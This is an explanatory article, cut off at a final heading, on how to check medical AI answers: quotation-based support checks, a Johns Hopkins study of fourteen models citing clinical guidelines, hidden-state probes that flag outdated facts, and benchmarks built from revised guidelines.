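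*GUIDE* (2026), a system for preparing clinical guidelines, tries to grade the evidence in full. It organizes study data into tables, calculates combined effects and has two AI agents rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. Experts resolve disagreements between the agents, but this step won't catch a mistake that both agents make. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that rates individual studies and links each judgment to a passage. The system also reads trial registrations and protocols, which can reveal that the researchers changed their main outcome after the trial began.

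### Signs a reader can check

Without such tools, a reader can still look for missing details. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, hedging words predicted errors no better than chance across 5,460 free-text answers from four models. Five other features show how far a claim may go beyond its evidence.

| Feature | "Magnesium lowers blood pressure" | A more careful version |
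|---|---|---|
| Population | Seems to apply to everyone | "In 84 adults with mild hypertension" |
| Tense | "Lowers" states a general rule | "Had lower blood pressure" |
| Causal verb | "Lowers" says magnesium is the cause | The same verb, if the study was a randomized trial |
| Effect size | Missing | "3 mmHg lower on average" |
| Study type | Missing | "In one 12-week trial with a placebo" |

The verb in a clinical claim needs to match the type of study behind it. "Reduces", "leads to" and "is effective in" describe causes, while "is associated with" and "is linked with" describe things that occur together. If a survey finds that people who take magnesium have lower blood pressure, the reason may be that they also exercise more. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used an automated classifier on 81,132 conclusions and found causal claims in 31.0% of them, so an answer may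 have copied its causal verb from its source paper.

An effect size can mislead if it gives only a relative change. A drug that "halves the risk" might reduce it from 40 in 100 people to 20, or from 2 in 1,000 to 1. The reader needs the starting risk to know which.

None of these features shows that a claim is wrong, and the true claim "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" has most of them. They matter most when an answer describes one study or a new treatment. The reader can then ask the model who took part, what kind of study it was and how large the effect was. Because a model can invent these details, the reader can check the reply against the study itself.

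## Checking each claim against a quotation from its source

Checking an answer against its sources takes time because the reader first has to find the relevant passage. An answering system can help by quoting that passage next to the claim. A person or a program can then check whether the quotation appears in the source and whether it supports the whole claim.

### Atomic facts and their sources

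The method began with splitting answers into small pieces. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and look for each fact in Wikipedia. The score was the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%, but its citations did not help identify errors, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones had citations.

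Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also had a language model compare each fact with retrieved passages. The best versions of this automated check came within two percentage points of the human scores. They were less reliable on individual facts, where errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

In SAFE, a later method described in *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits the answer into facts, searches the web for evidence on each one and judges whether the results support it. Other versions split answers differently. VeriScore, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on, considers only claims that evidence could verify. *MedScore* (2025) gives the model new examples of how to split medical answers, because FActScore's examples came from biographies.

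These methods look for evidence after the model has answered. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model, GopherCite, to supply a word-for-word quotation from a web page with its answer. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only text from the page, so the model couldn't invent a passage.

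Many systems give only links. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit, used a language model to judge whether the web sources that models cited for medical questions supported their answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that half or more of the responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that working links did not guarantee full support, even for models with retrieval. An audit that checks only whether sources exist would miss this problem. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from a clinical AI tool and confirmed none as fabricated, but it did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

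### Four checks on every answer

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether models can back every clinical claim with a quotation. They used four American guidelines, which cover heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each of 74 subsections, GPT-4o mini wrote three questions: one asking for a fact, one about a particular patient and one about how to discuss the options with a patient.

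Fourteen models answered these 222 questions in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation for each claim. All the models received the same guideline sections, so differences in search couldn't affect the comparison. For about 92% of questions, these included the section the question came from, which made the test easier than ordinary clinical use.

Each answer then went through four checks:

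1. Find the claims. Software removes the citations and splits the text into sentences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. Look for a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Look for the quotation in the cited section. The program ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation style. It accepts an ellipsis if the parts on either side appear in the right order.
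4. Judge the support. DeepSeek V4 Flash sees the question, the claim and its valid quotations. It decides whether they support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it. The majority of three attempts decides the verdict.

The searches for citations and quotations follow exact rules, while finding the claims and judging the support depend on a model.

Exact rules can still give a misleading result. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer, so only 49.6% of its claims had one. If each citation could count for up to five claims, the figure would be 86.3%. A quotation could also use an ellipsis to leave out an important condition, such as "in patients without kidney disease". This risk was small here, because only 7.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations and at most 2.1% of any other model's needed the ellipsis rule to pass.

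The final check is stricter than FActScore because it treats a whole sentence as one claim. If four of a sentence's five facts are supported, the sentence would score 0.8 in FActScore, but the final check wouldn't count it as fully supported.

### How far to trust the judge

Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims and their quotations without seeing the model's verdicts. The verdicts matched one researcher's labels on 91.4% of the claims and the other's on 88.6%, about as often as the two researchers' labels matched each other (91.4%).

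In every disagreement, the model gave the lower rating. Both people agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" ratings. Of the 30 claims it rated partly supported, one person rated four as fully supported and the other rated five. If the same proportions held for Claude Opus 5, the share of its claims rated fully supported would rise from 37% to between 45% and 47%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and covered many models.

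Other judges gave different levels but a similar gap between models. The table covers only claims with a valid quotation.

| Judge | Full support, Claude Opus 5 | Full support, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.9% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.6% | 64.1% |

The comparison between the two models is therefore more dependable than either percentage.

### Accurate quotations that support too little

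The next table shows the share of all claims that passed each check, for six of the fourteen models.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a valid quotation | Quotations support the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
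| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Most models now copy text accurately without special training or software to constrain them. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check. In 2022, GopherCite copied text perfectly only about 75% of the time when nothing forced it to. But Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims.

A small part of the gap arises because Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, which contain more details to support. Among claims with a valid quotation, 52% of Opus 5's sentences had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had matched GPT-5.4's mix of sentence lengths but kept its own success rate at each length, it would have reached about 45%, still far below GPT-5.4's 77%.

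The instructions also affected the results. The researchers first requested a "short" passage, which may lead a model to leave out a necessary detail. When they instead requested a passage that supported every point in the claim, the share of claims with full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Some of that rise may be due to chance. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeats of the original test, so the headline figure of 37.1% was the lowest of its three results.

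*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between exact quotation and actual support on a simpler task. Three models were asked whether each of 200 cancer trials had accepted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease or both, and had to quote the abstract as evidence. Depending on the model, 83.3 to 91.2% of runs contained exact quotations. But a model acting as judge considered only 48.0 to 78.8% of the answers with evidence to be supported by their quotations.

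### Additions and overstatements

When a quotation did not fully support its claim, the judge in the Johns Hopkins study also classified the problem. The aspirin example below paraphrases a real answer by Claude Opus 5, and the other two are invented to fit the researchers' definitions.

| Problem | Quotation | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Counsel the patient about low-dose aspirin (81 mg a day) to reduce the risk of preeclampsia | Counsel her about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia |
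| Strength inflation | A home monitor may be reasonable for adults with high blood pressure | Adults with high blood pressure should use a home monitor |
| Scope inflation | Adults with diabetes should have a yearly kidney test | Adults should have a yearly kidney test |

The aspirin quotation gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, which the claim added. Additions like this made up 347 of Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. Another 40 were strength inflation and nine were scope inflation. In the remaining five, the claim presented an association as a cause.

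Strength inflation, such as changing "may be reasonable" to "should", is a direct form of unwarranted confidence because guideline panels use the first phrase to signal a weaker recommendation. A reader can catch it by comparing the verbs in the claim and the quotation. The counts of strength inflation are uncertain, partly because the two people who validated the judge assessed how much of each claim the quotation supported but did not classify the problem. The судge models also disagreed, with DeepSeek finding 40 cases in Opus 5's answers and GPT-5 mini finding 22.

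### Wrong claims or missing quotations

An addition may come from another part of the guideline, or the answering model may have made it up. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash check the partly supported claims with additions. It had to search all the sections the answering model had received and copy out passages that supported the missing details. A program then confirmed that the passages appeared in those sections.

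The search succeeded for 316 of the 345 such claims by Opus 5. Adding the 244 claims that already had full support gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. GPT-5.4's share rose to 92.7%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6.

Opus 5's support was therefore incomplete mostly because the model quoted too little of the evidence it had. This is better than inventing details, but a nurse who wants to confirm the starting week for aspirin still has to open the guideline, which the quotation should have made unnecessary.

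The 85.1% also depends on a model's judgement. The program confirmed that the passages existed, but the researchers report no human check that the passages supported the claims. If DeepSeek accepted passages that did not support them, the true figure is lower.

The other 98 claims aren't necessarily wrong either. The search found no support for 29 of them. The researchers didn't run it on the 54 that overstated their quotations, the 13 without a valid quotation or the two whose quotations supported nothing in the claim. Leaving claims out of the search matters more for weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 38.6% after the search, but the search left out the 43% of its claims that had no valid quotation, and some of those may be in the guidelines too.

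### When the quotation matches and the answer is still wrong

A claim can match its source and still be false. When someone asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On a set of questions that invite false answers, raters judged 59.3% of the answers from one version of GopherCite plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

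Clinical guidelines are more reliable than advertising, but a system may also quote a single small or unrepresentative study. Menick and colleagues note that a quoted study can seem convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* warns that a second source that agrees may not help, because both may rely on the same evidence.

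The checks also can't detect what an answer leaves out. A model could recommend a drug and quote the guideline accurately without mentioning that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen after losing her place in the line of succession.

Some true claims fail this check because no short passage states them. To support "no US president was ever an AI researcher", a model would have to quote the occupations of every president. The same problem can arise when a clinician asks whether any guideline recommends a certain treatment and the answer is no.

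A quotation that seems to support a wrong answer can also make the error harder for a reader to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their original answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

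The passages helped most when the system was right. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the system's correct one in 76.9% of cases when they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34.0% when they thought none did. But perceived support did harm when the physician was right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported the system's answer, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

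Those last numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the passages at random, so some questions may have had more persuasive wrong answers. Support was still a useful sign overall. The system was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others.

An exact quotation can also come from a superseded source. The Johns Hopkins collection includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease alongside guidelines on blood pressure and cholesterol from 2025 and 2026. If a newer guideline has changed any of the 2019 advice, a model can quote the old advice word for word and still pass all four checks.

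## Reading signs of outdated knowledge inside the model

When a model answers from memory, the reader has no source document whose date they can check. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of outdated knowledge in the model's hidden states, training a linear probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the training cutoff.

They call such a change drift. A fact has drifted for a given model if the recorded answer at the model's cutoff differs from the recorded answer now. The records come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, as it stood on 27 April 2026. Josh Shapiro replaced Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, so the fact of who governs the state has drifted for Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022, but not for Mistral 7B, whose cutoff was a year later.

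### Old answers and invented ones

The researchers sorted answers into five categories. The examples are from Llama 2.

| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | What the model gave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right name | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A name already out of date at the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
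| Stale recall | Yes | A name already out of date at the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The name that was right at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name not in the fact's history | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

An outdated answer needs different handling from an invented one. If the model names a former coach, a search for the latest appointment will probably fix the answer. If it invents a coach, it may have little information about the club, and its other claims about the club also need checking.

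A separate probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99, depending on the model. The figure for Qwen2.5 is uncertain because that model gave only 18 stale-recall answers in the dataset. Some names counted as invented may belong to real office-holders missing from Wikidata.

Token probabilities contain some of the same information. The average entropy at the start of the answer was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale ones and 2.93 for invented ones. But the ranges overlap a lot. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale answers, and 31% of stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

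### How the probe works

The dataset has 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners. Wikidata gives the day each person or owner took over. The questions cover the years 2010 to 2026. Six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered them.

For each answer, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the first content word. The probe multiplies each number in that hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the fact has changed. They trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about a fact in the same set, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing that a certain club had changed its coach.

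A probe could still score well by detecting only the year in the question and nothing about the fact, because questions about 2026 often concern appointments made after a 2022 cutoff and questions about 2014 can't. When the researchers included all years, AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98.

They therefore trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. The probe could then no longer rely on separating early years from late ones, but part of the shortcut remained, because an office is more likely to have a new holder three years after the cutoff than one year after it. To test for this, the researchers deleted the year and similar cues from the questions. The AUROC of the already trained probe fell only from 0.919 to 0.881, averaged over five models. Rewording the questions or adding typos also made little difference.

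### Results on six models

On the later years, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.870, when each model's layer was chosen using only training facts. An early version of the paper reported 0.83 to 0.95, but those figures came from choosing each model's best layer after comparing results across all layers.

In an extension to 18 kinds of facts, the probe averaged 0.821 on kinds it hadn't trained on. Tayebi Arasteh's probe for evidence grades did much worse on an unfamiliar grading framework, where it was close to guessing.

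Methods designed to detect errors or uncertainty averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 on the same task. They included token entropy, semantic entropy and probes trained on whether answers were right. The early version of the paper called such methods "blind to drift by construction", because the drift probe's direction was almost perpendicular (at least 82 degrees) to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes.

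The angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A simpler method, which subtracts the average hidden state of one group of answers from that of another, gave a drift direction that did overlap with those for correctness and uncertainty. The cosines ranged from 0.09 to 0.60 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.

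The researchers also removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC barely changed, even after they removed ten directions for either property, but ten may be too few to show that drift is separate from correctness. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, a newly trained probe could still recover the information after the first probe's direction was removed. Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe could do better than chance, up to a limit of 100 or 256 depending on the model's size.

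Another, simpler explanation for the other methods' poor scores is that the models got most of the questions wrong whether or not the fact had changed. Over all years, Llama 2 answered about 14% of questions on unchanged facts correctly. Suppose a perfect error detector gives every wrong answer the same high score, and every answer about a changed fact is wrong. The detector ranks a changed fact above an unchanged one in the 14% of cases where the model answered the unchanged one correctly, and ties them in the other 86%. Its AUROC for drift is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5, or 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.62 across the six models.

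So even a perfect error detector would have scored poorly on this test. With a model that answered 80% of unchanged facts correctly, its highest possible score would be 0.90. The results show that the drift probe measures something other methods don't, but they don't show that error detectors would be useless for finding outdated answers in a better model.

### How a model could register a change it never saw

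A model's hidden states can't contain information about events that happened after its training data ended. Unless that data includes stray documents from after the official cutoff, the probe must rely on something in the training text that suggests a change is more likely.

One possible explanation for the drift result is that models represent which facts can change at all. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to separate changeable facts, such as a footballer's team, from fixed ones, such as a place of birth. On kinds of facts absent from their training, the probes were right 74 to 89% of the time, compared with 60 to 64% for a classifier that used only the words in the question templates. Models therefore represent changeability, but this can explain only part of the drift result, since all four kinds of facts in the main test are changeable.

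Some changeable facts change more often than others, though, and the researchers tested this with a baseline that needs no access to the model. For each fact, they divided the number of changes before the cutoff by the number of years on record to get a yearly rate ρ. A question about a date t years after the cutoff scores 1 − e^(−ρt), which assumes a constant rate of change, as in the earlier example. A club that changed its coach six times in 12 years has a rate of 0.5, so a question about a date two years after the cutoff scores 0.63. For an organization that changed its chair once in the same 12 years, the score is 0.15.

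| Kind of fact | AUROC of change frequency | AUROC of drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Head coaches | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Chairs | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Owners | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| All four together | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The table covers the 92% of questions about facts with at least one recorded change before the cutoff. For the other 8%, the baseline gives every question the same score, while the probe still reached 0.777. The probe's output therefore reflects more than how often a fact changed in the past.

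But the baseline leaves out clues that a person would use, such as how long someone has been in office or when the next election is. Pennsylvania's constitution barred Wolf from a third consecutive term, and the parties had chosen their candidates by May 2022, four months before Llama 2's cutoff. A model could have learned from the news that Wolf was about to leave. A baseline that included terms of office and election dates would be a harder test of whether the probe finds anything beyond such clues.

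Another result fits the idea that the probe depends on clues in the text. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's office-holders appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. None of the six models is known to have trained on exactly this collection, so the counts only roughly indicate what was in their training data.

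The other result concerns a possible internal record of when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of made-up names, one set after another. A linear probe could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe. After 30 further rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, the accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. Such a signal could mark a fact as old, but it wouldn't show that the fact had since changed. Developers also usually mix old and new documents during training instead of presenting them in order.

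### The same question to two models

Elbadry and colleagues argue that their probe reads what a particular model has learned, not just features of the question. To test this, they asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. If they are right, the model with the earlier cutoff should get a high drift score and the later one a low score. Across 12 pairs of models, a randomly chosen score from the earlier model was higher than one from the later model 97.5 to 99.8% of the time.

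This rules out the question's wording as the only influence on the score. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Two probes could use the same information, such as how changeable a fact is and which year the question mentions, and still give opposite scores because their training put the boundary at different dates. The comparison also used more questions than the usual test set could supply. The Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 pair had 985, while a fifth of Llama 2's later-year questions is only about 400. Unless the researchers took extra steps to keep these questions out of the training data, the probe had trained on many of them.

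A better control might be to train a probe on one model's hidden states with the other model's labels. If that probe did just as well, the signal would have little to do with what each model had learned by its cutoff.

### Changing the hidden states

The researchers also tested whether a direction in the models' hidden states associated with stale answers affects what the models write. They calculated this direction as the difference between the average hidden states for stale and correct answers about heads of government. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and at most 9% of answers from three other models. Adding a large amount of it made the former leader's name less likely and, in most of the five models tested, made the current leader's name somewhat more likely.

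These experiments provide little evidence about the drift probe, because the direction they changed is almost perpendicular to the probe's, with an average cosine of 0.06. Adding the direction also lowered the probability of invented names and, in three of five models, even of correct ones. The researchers conclude that it shifts probability between competing names. Removing the direction had little effect, but this doesn't show that staleness doesn't affect the models' answers, since, as Jiang found, the information can survive elsewhere in the hidden state.

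### Choosing which answers to check

The probe's most practical use is choosing which answers to check when there isn't time to check them all. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could look up only 20% of its answers. Each method ranked the questions, and the system replaced its answers to the top 20% with the correct ones.

| Method of choosing | Share of stale facts found |
|---|---|
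| Random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| First-word entropy | 45% |
| Change frequency | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

If 100 of 1,000 answers were stale and someone had time to check 200, they would find 63 of the stale ones by using the drift probe to choose which to check, 49 by using change frequency and 20 by picking at random. For facts with no earlier change on record, the probe has almost no advantage, finding 48% of stale answers compared with 44% for first-word entropy.

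First-word entropy found 45% of stale facts in a fifth of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with token entropy's AUROC of only 0.53 in the main comparison. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the drift probe and 71.7% with random checking. Random checking could reach 71.7% only if about 65% of the unchecked answers were right, but the models answered only 7 to 22% of the full set of questions correctly. The simulation must have counted accuracy differently, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than their accuracy figures.

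In a related test on four models, the researchers considered only answers that named a real past or present office-holder, which excluded most invented answers. With the same budget, the drift probe found 54 to 84% of the stale errors, depending on the model, while the best of nine other methods averaged 34%. This test is better evidence for the probe than the main comparison, because fewer of the unchanged facts had invented answers.

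### Where the method can be used

Only the developer could run the probe on a commercial model such as Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders can use change frequency if they have a dated history of the fact, and the simulation suggests this simple method gets them a good part of the benefit.

Without a history, a model can still predict from the question itself whether the answer is likely to change. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained models to predict how long a fact will stay true. Discarding answers about short-lived facts improved calibration on questions about the present. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, built a small classifier that reads only the question and predicts whether its answer will change. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.906 across seven languages,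 compared with 0.807 for GPT-4.1. The classifier can identify questions that need a search, but not which answers are wrong. When used alone to predict whether a small Llama model had answered correctly, its score had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

Even a developer would have trouble using the drift probe on a new model. Training it requires examples of facts that have changed since the cutoff, and a month after the cutoff there are few. If the cutoff is uncertain, the developer can leave out facts that changed close to it. With a margin of 12 months on either side, AUROC on the 18 kinds of facts fell only from 0.882 to 0.840. But the probe's training and test facts came from the same years, so this evaluation did not test whether a probe trained on changes up to 2026 would work on changes in 2027, as a developer would need it to.

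The six models have cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading models, so it's unclear how well the method would work on those. The facts are also unusually simple, because an office passes from one person to another on a known day and the old name is then wrong. A revised clinical guideline, by contrast, may change the dose for one group of patients, keep it for another and weaken a recommendation from "should" to "may", so labeling the whole guideline as changed or unchanged would be inaccurate.

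## Clinical guidelines that have been revised

Clinical guidelines have dated versions, so researchers can find advice that changed between two versions and test which one a model follows. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, TempoMed-Bench.

### Turning revisions into questions

The researchers began with 23,195 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, that had "guideline" in their title or article type. Language models then did most of the work:

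1. Link the versions. A model picked out the guidelines issued by professional societies and listed earlier ones by the same organization on the same topic. After some additions and corrections, there were 3,411 guideline histories, many with only one earlier version.
2. Find the changes. Where both full texts were available, a model looked for recommendations that had changed for the same patients and the same decision. A second model checked the results, which left 721 differences.
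3. Write the questions. For each difference, a model wrote a multiple-choice question in the style of an American medical exam. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers (distractors) and "I don't know".

One question is how to diagnose a 45-year-old Korean woman under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline. She has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. The correct option is to confirm excess fat from her waist measurement, then diagnose clinical obesity because of her diabetes and fatty liver. The outdated option is to decide against diagnosing obesity because her BMI is below 25. The distractors are to rely on her waist alone, or to order a body-fat scan but wait until her BMI reaches 25.

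In the 2022 guideline, the diagnosis depended on BMI, so the option that is now outdated was correct then. The researchers could therefore test a model's knowledge of the older version by changing only "2024" to "2022".

### What the models chose

Each model answered every question three times, with the options arranged or labelled differently. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Distractor | "I don't know" | Unusable answer |
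|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 8.89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 8.98% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 9.12% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.68% | 15.58% | 6.33% | 24.36% | 0.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.59% | 0.18% |

GPT-4o looks much worse than GPT-5 mainly because it more often declined to choose a recommendation. When it did choose, it chose the current one 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.

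When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one in 84% of cases, compared with 64% for Llama-3.1-8B. The stronger model's errors may therefore be harder to notice, because most are advice that a medical society once gave and that a doctor may remember from training.

### Why "before the cutoff" does not mean safe

Guan and colleagues found that model accuracy declined roughly in a straight line with the year of the current guideline, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training data, while other papers have cited older guidelines for years. The finding conflicts with the common rule of thumb that a model can be trusted on anything published before its cutoff, since accuracy would then stay level up to that date.

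Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found a similar decline using a different source. Their dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions based on Cochrane systematic reviews. Five models had a lower average score on questions from every year after 2016 than on those from any earlier year, although their training data ran into 2023. The researchers also searched the public training data of another model, OLMo 2, for the reviews' titles and found that the titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

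A model's accuracy can decline gradually for more recent guideline changes even if it has either learned each change or missed it. Suppose a model correctly answers 85% of questions about changes it has learned and 45% of questions about those it has missed. If it has learned 90% of the changes from 2014, 60% from 2019 and 30% from 2024, its accuracy for those years will be 81%, 69% and 57%.

This could also explain a result that seems to contradict the others. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested models with 363 questions about differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of one American guideline on treating COVID-19. Accuracy was much higher for models whose training period included the newer version. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored over 90%, well above GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, which had earlier cutoffs. People wrote so much about COVID-19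 treatment that models probably learned these changes faster than most other guideline changes.

With only two versions on one topic, however, the test can't show how accuracy changes from year to year. The models with earlier cutoffs were also from an older generation, so their lower scores may partly reflect weaker reasoning. The paper argues that training dates matter more than size, but it compared models that differed in many other ways too.

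Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge is much more current on some subjects than others. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked it about monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Its accuracy fell to chance for data after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. The same model had information about the June 2023 COVID-19 guidance but apparently almost none about inflation figures from 2022.

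Models can also give advice that matches guidelines published after their release. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 20 such cases for GPT-4o in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. In some cases, the new guideline repeated an older recommendation. In others, the advice had already appeared elsewhere, or the automatic judge was too lenient. The study also found that GPT-5 recognized 79% of the recommendations applied in a conversation but named the right guideline for only 30%. A model that can't identify the guideline behind its advice will probably also struggle to identify the version.

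### Questions about older versions

Doctors and researchers sometimes need the old advice, for example to judge whether a decision made in 2022 was reasonable at the time. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, accuracy fell to between 25 and 54% of its level on the current version, depending on the model. They suggest that the models may have lost the older advice through training.

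But a model could get a similar result by ignoring the year. It would choose the same options as before, so its score on the older version would equal the share of outdated answers it gave previously. For the 14 models, that would be between 17% and 51% of their accuracy on current advice, close to the range the researchers found. Some of the models may know the old advice but not use the date.

In a further test, models were asked whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 placed the change at the right time in only 3.64% of cases, and its answers were inconsistent in 78.18%. The test is very strict because each case requires 54 answers. A model with an independent 95% chance of giving each expected answer would get all 54 in only about 6% of cases.

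The expected answers are also questionable for the earliest years. The researchers wanted the model to agree with the old recommendation in every year before the update, but the older guidelines date from 2001 at the earliest. A model could therefore lower its score by correctly answering that no such guideline existed in 2000.

Guan and colleagues also tested two systems that let a model search for medical literature. The figures in the table appear to leave out unusable and "I don't know" answers, which would explain why GPT-5 starts at 79.7% instead of 70.69%.

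| Model and search system | Current version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.35% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.93% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.56% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.73% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.87% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.55% | 43.62% |

The changes ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points to a gain of 14.14. GPT-5 made some use of the year even without search, since ignoring it would have scored about 17% on the older versions. Search helped most with the older versions, but even the best combination got only about half of them right. In one failure, the system found the right guideline but also retrieved other web pages, which may have confused the model.

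### Changed conclusions and invented guidelines

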